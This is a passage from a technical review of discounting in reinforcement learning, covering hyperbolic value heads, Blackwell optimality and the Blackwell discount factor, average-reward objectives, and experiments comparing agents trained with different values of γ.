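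Sharing the next action across heads does not make the agent time-consistent if the heads' weights stay fixed, because the average in each state counts delays from that state, as if the episode were just beginning. Moghimi and colleagues call this "theoretically incoherent", because the agent's objective resets at every step and its policy may not be optimal for any single objective. Schultheis and colleagues similarly object that a value that depends only on the state cannot describe an agent whose preferences change as time passes.

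Fixed weights have a reasonable interpretation when the heads share their next action and learning converges. Given how the agent will act later, no single change of action would increase the hyperbolic return counted from the present. This is an equilibrium between the agent's present and future selves. Erhan Bayraktar and co-authors (2024) studied such equilibria as solutions in their own right, though they need not be the best plan as judged from the first step.

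### Hyperbolic action selection on Atari and Procgen

Fedus and colleagues tested the hyperbolic average on Atari by adding it to Rainbow. Their Hyper-Rainbow agent acts on the weighted sum of its heads, whereas Multi-Rainbow has the same heads but acts only on the one with the largest γ. On a random subset of 19 games, with three runs each, Hyper-Rainbow beat Rainbow on 14 but did not differ significantly from Multi-Rainbow.

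They did not find this surprising, because hyperbolic discounting should help only if the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small early rewards and large later ones. Atari games are stable and repetitive, with little uncertain risk beyond the emulator's random repetition of actions.

The settings may also have weakened the test. For Multi-Rainbow the paper lists k = 0.01 and a cap of 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same values, the cap removed 63% of the total weight, and the remaining curve was far from hyperbolic. Relative to an immediate reward, a reward 100 steps away would have a weight of about

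$$\frac{0.99^{100}}{1+0.01\times 100} \approx 0.18$$

compared with 0.5 under true hyperbolic discounting and 0.37 at γ = 0.99. An average of heads that all have γ of at most 0.99 can never be more patient than the head at 0.99. The comparison therefore shows little about the long tail that distinguishes hyperbolic discounting from exponential discounting.

Ali and colleagues found a small advantage for hyperbolic action selection on Procgen. They used k = 0.1 with the same cap, which keeps 90% of the weight. Their agent averaged advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the state's value, instead of Q-values. Choosing actions this way was marginally better than using the largest γ in most of the 16 games, and also better when they combined the results from all the games. They conclude that learning several horizons has benefits beyond serving as an auxiliary task.

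With k = 0.1, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.09, so this agent also discounted delayed rewards more heavily than one with γ = 0.99. Since it trained on only 200 levels per game, discount regularization could explain part of its advantage on new levels. Ali and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that acted on a single intermediate γ, which could have separated the two explanations.

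### Time-dependent values

An agent can keep its original hyperbolic objective if its Q-values depend on the time step. Moghimi and colleagues write the corresponding Bellman equation as

$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)}\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')\right]$$

where $d(t)$ is the weight of a reward $t$ steps after the start. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the factor in front of the maximum rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at step 9. Taking the maximum is valid here because the agent judges every action by the same objective, fixed at the start. In a task with a known end, the agent can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step.

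Schultheis and colleagues derived a continuous-time version in 2022, in which $d$ is a survival function and the current hazard rate replaces a constant discount rate. They trained a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times. In one simulated task, an agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. The agent learned to spend at first and invest later, once the risk of the task ending seemed low. In another, the agent first moved to a small nearby reward, waited there, and later crossed to a larger distant one. With exponential discounting, the values did not change over time and neither reversal occurred.

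These reversals are part of a consistent plan, because the plan accounts from the start for the agent becoming more patient if it survives. The method needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and it was demonstrated only on these two small problems.

Schultheis and colleagues also prove that plain hyperbolic values can be infinite. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the total weight over $T$ steps with k = 0.05 grows without limit, roughly as 20 ln(1 + T/20). Raising the hyperbolic weight to a power greater than 1 makes the total finite for bounded rewards. Capping γ also makes it finite, because the sum over heads then behaves like exponential discounting at long delays. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only episodes that end.

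Moghimi and colleagues combine the time-dependent objective with value heads. If head $i$ has a starting weight $w_i$, its weight at step $t$ is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j^t}$$

Suppose two heads, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, start with equal weights. After 20 steps the weights are 13% and 87%, so the agent has become more patient. This is the same calculation as updating a belief about the hazard rate. An agent that at first considered the two survival rates equally likely would assign them these probabilities after surviving 20 steps.

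They tested this on 50 Atari games, using ten heads, k = 0.05 and a cap of 0.999. They trained each agent for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three runs per game, and measured performance by the sum of clipped rewards.

| Compared with | Games in which the time-dependent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with the time step as an input | 33 of 50 | 8% |
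| The same heads, acting on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| One exponential discount, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The time-dependent agent receives the step number as an input. Giving the same input to the agent with fixed weights halved the median difference, so part of the original advantage came from this input. The two exponential agents did not have it, so comparisons with them combine the effect of the discount with that of the extra information.

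The remaining advantage could come from time consistency, as Moghimi and colleagues conclude, or from a longer horizon. With k = 0.05, the one-step factor $d(t+1)/d(t)$ is 0.952 at the start and exceeds 0.99 after about 80 decisions, or five seconds of play. The time-dependent agent therefore has a longer horizon than an agent with γ = 0.99 for nearly all of a long game, while the agent with fixed weights starts again from 0.952 at every decision. Undiscounted clipped rewards favour the longer horizon even in a game where no preference reversal occurs.

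A simulated savings task tests the change in preferences more directly. An agent invests money over 30 periods and can buy one goal halfway through and a second, twice as valuable, at the end. It bought the early goal in 23% of episodes without discounting, 28% with γ = 0.99, and 44% with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05. Its average undiscounted utility was 1,702, 1,670 and 1,612, respectively. The hyperbolic agent was more impatient, as intended, and this lowered its score when rewards were summed without discounting.

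Another recent proposal, *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026), gives up the Bellman equation. Ko and Huh trace the difficulty to the fact that only exponential discounting has both weights that multiply from step to step and a factor that is the same at every time. Their method simulates whole trajectories and improves the policy with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that optimal control paths must satisfy. They report better accuracy and stability on hyperbolic and survival-based problems where methods that learn value functions diverged. The policy does not come from comparing Q-values, so the method is an alternative to hyperbolic value heads rather than a new way to read their outputs.

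## When the best discounted policy is also the best undiscounted one

Even if learning works perfectly and the greedy policy is the best one for the training discount, another policy can have a higher undiscounted score, because the two objectives weight later rewards differently. More data or a larger network would not help, but moving γ closer to 1 often does. In some tasks, though, a lower γ gives a better score, and in others no γ gives the two objectives the same best policy.

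### Three grids with a twelve-step limit

The metric gap, as van Seijen and colleagues define it, is

$$\Delta_F = F(\pi^*) - F(\pi_l^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy by the performance metric $F$, the undiscounted score over $h$ steps, and $\pi_l^*$ is the best policy for the discounted return. They calculated the gap at different values of γ for three small grids, in which an agent collects positive objects, avoids negative ones and has 12 steps to score.

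In one grid, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later. An agent with a low γ refuses, so the gap between the best discounted policy and the best undiscounted one shrinks as γ rises. For example, accepting a penalty of 1 now for a reward of 5 seven steps later is worthwhile only if $5\gamma^7 > 1$, which requires γ above about 0.79.

A low γ works better on another grid, which contains a small and a large object. The agent has time to take both only if it takes the small one first. Suppose the agent starts on a straight line, with an object worth 1 three steps to its left and an object worth 3 five steps to its right. Taking the small one first brings rewards at steps 3 and 11, while taking the large one first brings them at steps 5 and 13.

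| Order | Discounted return at γ = 0.5 | Discounted return at γ = 0.9 | Score after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object first | 0.25 | 1.86 | 4 |
| Large object first | 0.19 | 2.25 | 3 |

At any γ above about 0.59, the agent collects the large object first and loses a point because the game ends before it reaches the small one. This result doesn't require a time limit. Van Seijen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored the agent by the number of steps it took to collect everything. In the example, one order takes 11 steps and the other takes 13.

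In the remaining grid, wind pushes the agent left 40% of the time, regardless of its action. The agent can risk being blown into a negative object or take a longer detour, and the best action in a given position depends on how many steps are left. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a similar example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds. With exponential discounting and no clock, the expected return from a position doesn't depend on when the agent gets there, so the best discounted policy always takes the same action in that position. No γ makes the best discounted policy match the best undiscounted one in this grid, but intermediate values come closest.

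### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy,

$$v = r + \gamma P v$$

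where $v$ lists the values of all the states, $r$ the expected rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities under the policy. Solving these linear equations gives each state's value as one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values in a state has the same form. It is therefore either zero at every γ or zero at only finitely many.

A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, so there is a γ below 1 above which the ranking of policies in each state never changes. A policy that is optimal at one γ above that threshold stays optimal at every higher γ below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates a consequence, which is that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

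A Blackwell-optimal policy has a discounted return at least as high as any other policy's for every γ just below 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, in tasks with a fixed maximum length, such a policy also has the highest undiscounted return. Each policy's return changes smoothly with γ, so the Blackwell-optimal policy's return must also be at least as high as any other's at γ = 1. In tasks that never end, where the undiscounted sum may be infinite, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest long-run average reward.

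A policy that is optimal without discounting is not always Blackwell-optimal. In Zhao's example, where the only reward is for reaching a goal, every route that reaches the goal is optimal without discounting, but only the fastest is Blackwell-optimal.

The theorem is consistent with the grid where a high γ loses a point, because it concerns the return from the whole task, while the score in the grid stops after 12 steps. If the state included the number of steps left, the time limit would become part of the MDP and the theorem would apply. In the example with two objects, an agent that can see the clock can take into account that there is no time to collect the small object after the large one. The discounted return is then $3\gamma^4$ for taking the large object first and $\gamma^2 + 3\gamma^{10}$ for taking the small one first and then the large one. The agent takes the large object first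 only for γ between about 0.59 and 0.92, and above 0.92 it collects both.

### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ as the smallest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They prove that every finite MDP has one below 1. A designer who knew $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ could train at any γ between it and 1 and get the best undiscounted policy, if learning were perfect.

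Their definition corrects the common mistake of looking for the γ from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. That γ can be too low, because a worse policy may tie with the Blackwell-optimal one at a higher γ. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, and the third gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two.

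| γ | Pays 1 now | Pays 6, then −8 | Pays 8/3, then −16/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |
| 1 (undiscounted) | 1 | −2 | 0.89 |

Taking the immediate reward is optimal without discounting and at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75, the action that gives rewards of 8/3 and then −16/9 is equally good, so an agent trained at that γ could learn either. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75.

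Raising γ can make the choice worse, as it did at the earlier fork with rewards of 50 and then −50. An agent with γ = 0.2 makes the right choice, while one with γ = 0.4 loses three points. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any list of values of γ, there is a task with only two policies in which the best policy changes at exactly those values. A designer who finds that two neighbouring values of γ give the same policy therefore cannot conclude that the threshold lies below them.

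### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 5 after 200, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.9916. More generally, if the later reward is $c$ times as large as the earlier one and arrives $D$ steps after it, the Blackwell discount factor is $c^{-1/D}$. It approaches 1 as the delay grows or as the rewards become more equal. For a reward of 1.1 that comes 1,000 steps after a reward of 1, it is 0.9999, which gives an effective horizon of about 10,500 steps.

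So no γ below 1 is high enough for all tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* points out that a single γ can work for any finite collection of tasks, since the highest of their thresholds is below 1. If delays can be arbitrarily long, there may be no such γ.

The threshold can also be low. In one navigation grid, Dewanto and Gallagher found it to be about 0.83, an effective horizon of six steps. Q-learning converged more slowly when γ was above this value and settled on worse policies when γ was below it. In three families of tasks, the threshold changed in complicated ways with the number of states and with a constant in the reward. They note that the threshold is hard to calculate even when all the transition probabilities and rewards are known.

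Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper limit that requires no special structure. Suppose that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $m$, and that no reward's numerator is larger than $r_\infty$. For a task with $|S|$ states, the threshold is below $1-\eta$, where

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \qquad L = 2|S|\, r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}$$

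The formula comes from a result in algebra on how close two roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can be. The polynomial here is zero at γ = 1 and at every γ where two policies tie.

The bound is extremely conservative. For a task with ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards in tenths up to 1, η is about $10^{-553}$. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that others can tighten the bound. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) addresses this problem and extends such bounds to two-player games. A bound that holds for every one-player task created by fixing one player's policy also holds for the game.

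Ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent a γ that close to 1. Just below 1, 64-bit numbers are about $10^{-16}$ apart, and the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1-10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, so an agent would no longer prefer the shorter of two routes to a goal. Large values also lose precision. If an agent earns an average of 1 per step forever, its values at γ = 0.9999999 are near ten million, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers differ by 1. A one-time gain of 0.4 is then lost to rounding.

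Dewanto and Gallagher therefore argue that γ has a practical upper limit, which depends on the implementation. Above it, the calculation effectively maximizes the average reward and can fail to distinguish a Blackwell-optimal policy from others with the same average reward. A usable γ has to lie between the Blackwell discount factor and this limit, so a task with long enough delays may have no usable γ.

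### A reachable goal that the agent never reaches

A γ below the threshold can cause worse problems than a slightly lower score. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot on a row of positions from 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. At each step it moves one position left or right, and a move from position $x$ costs $x+1$. If it moves left from position 0, it stays there at a cost of 1.

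Starting from 0, the robot can reach the goal for a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If it stays at 0 instead, it pays 1 at every step forever, so its total cost is infinite. With discounting, the two costs are

$$C_{\text{goal}} = 1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4, \qquad C_{\text{stay}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

| γ | Discounted cost of reaching the goal | Discounted cost of staying at 0 | Best discounted policy from 0 |
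|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 10 | Stay forever |
| 0.95 | 13.1 | 20 | Go to the goal |

The two costs are equal at γ ≈ 0.916. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, twice the distance to the goal, but the robot still never sets off, because discounting reduces the infinite cost of staying to 10 and the cost of reaching the goal only from 15 to 11.4. At the same γ, a robot that starts at position 1 moves back to 0 and stays there, while one that starts at 2, 3 or 4 heads for the goal.

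Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version for tasks in which the robot can reach the goal but can also move in a cycle. For any such layout, some choice of positive costs and γ makes the best discounted policy miss the goal. They consider discounting a dangerous departure from the true cost in robotics, where costs represent quantities such as time or energy. In their view, designers who raise γ towards 1 can only hope to avoid the problem, because they don't know how high γ must be.

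This example depends on the unequal costs. If every move cost 1, reaching the goal would cost $(1-\gamma^5)/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every γ, so the robot would always go to the goal.

### Cycles that seem to defeat every γ

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that raising γ can fail to close the gap at all when a task contains cycles. Their example has two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives −1, and leaving from the second gives −1, so the best undiscounted return from the first state is −2. The agent can also return from the second state to the first, for a reward equal to γ. The discounted return of going round forever is

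$$-1 + \gamma\cdot\gamma - \gamma^2 + \gamma^3\cdot\gamma - \dots = -1$$

because every later loss cancels the gain just before it. Leaving has a discounted return of −1 − γ, which is always lower. The best discounted policy therefore goes round forever at every γ below 1, although each round loses 1 − γ points and the undiscounted total falls without limit.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the task stays the same while γ changes. In the example, one of the rewards is itself γ, so each γ comes with a different task. If we fix that reward at $c$, going round is better than leaving only if

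$$\gamma^2 + \gamma < 1 + c$$

For $c$ = 0.99, the agent leaves at any γ above about 0.9967, which is the Blackwell discount factor of this task. As $c$ approaches 1, so does the threshold, and its distance from 1 is about a third of $c$'s. Every task in the family has a threshold, but no single γ is above all of them. A designer therefore cannot choose a safe γ without knowing the rewards, although raising γ far enough works in any given task.

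Yin and colleagues also derive a bound on the undiscounted loss of a policy learned with γ. Two of its three terms vanish as the training error goes to zero. The remaining one is

$$2 L_{\max}\sqrt{\xi}\,(1-\gamma)\,B$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest possible episode, ξ measures how unevenly the training data covers what a policy might do, and $B$ is the largest Q-value that the network can output. If the agent can cycle forever, $L_{\max}$ is infinite and so is the bound. An infinite upper bound does not mean that the loss is large, and by Blackwell's theorem the loss from the objective alone is zero above the threshold. Even in tasks that end, the bound need not shrink as γ rises, because $B$ may have to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

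Their proposed remedies leave γ alone and change what the agent learns from. One is to give the end of an episode a value of its own, in place of the usual 0. In the example, an exit worth 2/γ raises the discounted return of leaving from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which beats −1. For a deterministic task with the same reward $r$ at every step and a value $V_T$ at the end, an episode of $n$ steps has a discounted return of

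$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(V_T - \frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If $r$ is positive, longer episodes are better without discounting. Discounting preserves this order as long as $V_T$ is below $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99. Above that value the order reverses, and the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible. If $r$ is negative, shorter episodes are better without discounting, and $V_T$ has to be above $r/(1-\gamma)$ to preserve that order. The usual value of 0 satisfies both conditions, so tasks with constant rewards need no correction.

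For other tasks, Yin and colleagues adjust the rewards in the stored data. Their algorithm ranks past episodes by undiscounted return, assigns them discounted returns in the same order and spreads each correction over that episode's rewards. They report that this makes training less sensitive to γ and improves results in tasks with long episodes. A Q-value learned from this data estimates a discounted sum of adjusted rewards rather than the game's own, so a reader cannot convert it into points.

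### An objective with no single best policy

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent can follow any policy. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) argues that without this assumption, the discounted objective breaks down in continuing tasks, which never end.

The argument starts from the usual definition, by which a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. If the agent can choose its action in each state separately, such a policy always exists. A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the optimal one may be among those it cannot represent. Suppose that only two policies are available:

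| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 8 |

Neither policy A nor policy B is better in both states, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other. Optimization requires a single number for each policy, so the designer has to choose how much weight each state gets. With equal weights, B scores 7.5 and A scores 7, but with 80% of the weight on state 1, A scores 8.8 and B scores 7.2.

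Naik and colleagues consider several ways to choose the weights. Using the probabilities of the starting states gives too much importance to the beginning of a life that never ends, and the agent may never see those states again. Weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there seems more natural, but then γ has no effect. If the agent's current state follows this long-run distribution, so do all its later states. Its expected reward at every future step is therefore the average reward $\bar r$, and the weighted value is

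$$\bar r + \gamma\bar r + \gamma^2\bar r + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

At any γ, the policy with the highest weighted value is the one with the highest average reward.

Q-learning does not maximize average reward at every γ, because the greedy policy compares actions within each state and ignores how its choices change the time spent in different states. In an example from Naik and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both lead back to the start after five steps, their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4 per step, but the greedy policy takes the immediate reward whenever $2\gamma^4 < 1$, which means γ below about 0.84.

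A higher γ solves this small task, as Blackwell's theorem implies. Naik and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it helps in practice. How high γ must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance, and training with a γ close to 1 is often unstable.

### The average reward as an alternative

They propose maximizing the average reward directly. This objective gives every policy a single number, so there is a best policy even among those a limited network can represent, and it needs no discount factor. Methods for this go back to Anton Schwartz's work of 1993 and include variants of Q-learning. To compute Q-values, these methods subtract the average reward from each reward, as reward centering does, but they don't discount. In the example with a choice every five steps, the best policy has an average reward of 0.4. Over one round,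 taking the delayed reward gives 2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0, and taking the immediate reward gives 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1. The action gap is therefore 1, the number of points lost by one wrong choice.

A designer can answer the 2019 argument by choosing how to weight the states. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the usual objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as the expected discounted return from the starting states. This gives each policy a single number. Naik and colleagues object only that this is the wrong number to maximize in a task that never ends. They do not object for ordinary episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards over an episode is a natural objective, though they consider tasks with extremely long episodes episodic only in name.

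For tasks of limited length, a version of Blackwell's result holds even when the agent cannot follow every policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* shows, under its assumptions, that a Blackwell discount factor exists for any finite set of available policies. A network whose weights have limited precision can represent only finitely many policies, so with a high enough γ, the best discounted policy among them would also be the best undiscounted one. The result does not ensure that training would find that policy.

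The average reward ignores anything the agent earns in a limited time. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the standard way to describe a game as an endless task is to let it continue after the end with rewards of 0. Every policy then has an average reward of 0, whatever its score. They suggest restarting the game each time it ends, so that the agent plays episodes forever. This requires every policy to reach the end eventually.

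Restarting also changes which policy counts as best. Suppose one policy scores 10 points in an episode of 100 steps and another scores 15 points in 200. The first has the higher average per step and the second the higher score per game, so average reward also has a metric gap for a designer who reports scores per game. The problem is more severe for the robot on the row of positions. If the robot returns to 0 after each visit to the goal and the return takes one step, a round trip brings a penalty of 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step. Staying at 0 brings a penalty of only 1 per step, so the robot would again never leave. Georgiev and colleagues add a bonus for each arrival, which by their formula would have to be at least 9 here. They prove that the best policy for a single trip is also the best for endless repetition only if the bonus lies within certain limits. In some tasks, a bonus large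 enough to make the robot leave would also make it prefer a shorter route with a larger total penalty.

The score and the average reward per step rank policies the same way when every episode has the same length. In simulated robot tasks with a fixed 1,000 steps, for example, the score is 1,000 times the average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore prefer the average reward when researchers evaluate agents over a fixed number of steps. They also list its drawbacks. Many average-reward methods assume that the agent's long-run average does not depend on where it starts, whereas the theory of discounted values holds for any finite MDP. Repeating the Bellman update without γ may also fail to converge.

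## Which goal the trained agent pursues

A designer who trains a DQN with γ = 0.99 and reports its game score can easily confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the network's output estimates the discounted return, the second is that the greedy policy acts on this estimate, and the third is that the agent pursues the score.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
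| The output estimates the discounted return | Let the agent play on, and compare the output with the return it collects, discounted at the training γ |
| The greedy policy acts on the estimate | True by construction for a DQN that always takes the highest output, but open to test where a separate network chooses the actions |
| The agent pursues the score | Find situations where the discounted and undiscounted returns favour different actions, and see which action the agent takes |

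On Atari, the Q-network's outputs are usually too high, and the greedy policy acts on them anyway. The agent's score does not show which return it pursues. The same policy is often best for both the discounted and undiscounted returns, so a high score is consistent with pursuing either one, and a low score may only mean that the agent learned badly. Judging the same agents by both returns comes closer to testing which one they pursue.

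### Agents judged by both returns

*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) introduces three simulated robot tasks that require planning over up to 2,000 steps. In PointTSP, the robot has to visit 15 zones on a map that changes every episode. Each new zone earns 1 point, and visiting them all earns another 0.01 points for every step left. TimedTSP gives each zone a deadline and ends the episode when the robot misses one. In ColourMatch, a visit changes a zone's colour, and the robot has to make six zones match.

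PPO, the policy-learning algorithm from the earlier sections, was trained at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and the resulting agents were compared on undiscounted return. Lower training discounts gave better final results on all three tasks, especially TimedTSP. The agents trained at γ = 1 therefore did worse on undiscounted return, the designer's objective, even though they were trained on it directly.

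Li and colleagues blame the noise in long undiscounted sums. They ran a half-trained policy 20 times from the same starting state and found that the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. To address this, they had the value network output a mean and a standard deviation for the return instead of a single number. Fitting this distribution by maximum likelihood divides each error's effect on the mean by the predicted variance, so states with very uncertain returns no longer dominate training. With this change, PPO at γ = 1 matched or outperformed ordinary PPO with discounting on all three tasks, though it generally needed more experience. The change did not help at γ = 0.99.

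They then measured their agents with both discounts, averaging over 500 episodes. The table includes Zone-goals, an agent in which one network, trained without discounting, picks the next zone and another steers towards it.

| Task and measure | PPO, γ = 0.99 | Modified PPO, γ = 1 | Zone-goals, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointTSP, return at γ = 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PointTSP, undiscounted return | 23.48 | 23.36 | 24.24 |
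| TimedTSP, return at γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| TimedTSP, undiscounted return | 14.15 | 16.19 | 21.95 |
| ColourMatch, return at γ = 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ColourMatch, undiscounted return | 16.45 | 16.33 | 18.95 |

On TimedTSP, the agent trained at γ = 0.99 has the highest discounted return, as its training objective would suggest, but the lowest undiscounted return, which is what the designer wanted to maximize. Its behaviour is consistent with this. On one map with two zones close to their deadlines, every run of the modified PPO at γ = 1 went straight to those zones. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed.

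In PointTSP, a nearer goal can closely match the one the score rewards. If every run visited all the zones, a return of 23.48 means that the robot finished with about 850 steps to spare. Discounted to the start of the episode at γ = 0.99, the finishing bonus then has a weight of roughly 0.00001, so it contributes almost nothing to the value of the first moves. The robot still finishes early because hurrying to the next zone usually helps it finish. However, Li and colleagues found that the agent often left outlying zones until last and finished later than Zone-goals, despite a faster start.

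In ColourMatch, however, Zone-goals wins by both measures, so PPO's shortfall there must have some cause besides discounting. Li and colleagues suspect that the task is harder to reason about.

### Choosing a population size

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, the December 2025 study that tuned a search algorithm, makes a similar comparison for Q-values. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of $n$ bits, and a Double DQN chooses how many candidate solutions it tries at each step. The plain reward is the improvement in the best solution minus the number of candidates evaluated. Over a run that finds the string, the improvements add up to the starting distance from it, so the undiscounted return equals this fixed distance minus the running time. At γ = 1, the training objective therefore matches the designer's measure, which is running time.

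With the plain reward at γ = 0.99, agents got stuck choosing the smallest population almost everywhere. That choice costs only about two evaluations per step, but the search takes many more steps. Suppose it takes 600 steps where a better policy would take 300 at the same cost per step. The better policy saves 600 evaluations, but at γ = 0.99 the saving is worth only

$$2 \times \frac{0.99^{300} - 0.99^{600}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.3$$

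so a small extra cost near the start can outweigh it.

The table gives running times on 300-bit strings, in evaluations per bit, for the plain reward and for a reward with a constant subtracted at every step to encourage exploration. The best known policy takes 5.75, and the policy given by a formula from theory takes 6.28.

| Training γ | Plain reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
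| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

Undiscounted training with the plain reward found good policies, but its learning curves fluctuated. Training with the shifted reward at γ = 0.99 was steadier. The shifted reward did worse at γ near 1, which the paper suggests is because the shift moves Q-values by up to $b/(1-\gamma)$ for a constant $b$. The shift also changes the objective, since at γ = 1 it penalizes the agent for the number of steps as well as for evaluations. The best policy for the shifted reward may not necessarily have the shortest running time.

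These figures describe the best policy saved during training. The researchers saved a policy every 2,000 steps, tested each one on actual running time, retested the top five, and reported the best. An agent could therefore produce a good result even if its learning later deteriorated.

A higher γ did not clearly improve PPO's results on this problem. At γ = 1, the variance of its returns grew exponentially with run length, and the remedy of Li and colleagues did not help. The paper attributes the difference between the algorithms to PPO estimating its updates directly from sampled returns, which makes it more sensitive than a Q-network to noise in those returns.

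### The critic's discount as a trade-off

PPO is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses the actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The two can have different discounts. Most practitioners give the critic a γ below 1 but judge the actor by undiscounted return. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) asked why this works in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

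Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on MuJoCo robot tasks of at most 1,000 steps with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best discount was always below 1. The usual explanation is a tradeoff between bias and variance. A critic with γ below 1 gives a biased estimate of the undiscounted return, but its targets vary less because distant rewards count for less. They looked for effects that this tradeoff doesn't explain.

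Training the critic on one-step targets, which contain much less noise than full returns, improved PPO at γ = 1 on four tasks, but a lower γ was still better. Averaging each target over several sampled actions should reduce the noise further. The averaging was mostly harmless or helpful at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 performance dropped sharply on four of six tasks. The extra samples lead to states on which the critic has not trained, so the drop suggests that a critic with a long horizon generalizes poorly.

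To separate horizon from noise, they replaced the discount with a fixed horizon. A critic for the next $H$ rewards has one head per horizon, and head $i$ learns from the head below it:

$$\hat v^{\,i}(s) \leftarrow \hat v^{\,i}(s) + \alpha\bigl(r + \hat v^{\,i-1}(s') - \hat v^{\,i}(s)\bigr), \qquad \hat v^{\,0} = 0$$

Changing $H$ changes how far ahead the critic looks, but no factor of γ shrinks the noise in the next state's value. When the shared network had exactly $H$ heads, the best $H$ was usually below 1,024. When the network always learned all 1,024 heads and the actor used head $H$, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. In that version the shared features have to support long horizons whatever $H$ is, so choosing a smaller $H$ doesn't make them easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues infer that different horizons need different features and that the features for long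 horizons can be harder to learn. They call the result a bias-variance-representation trade-off, but don't claim that the features always get harder to learn as γ rises.

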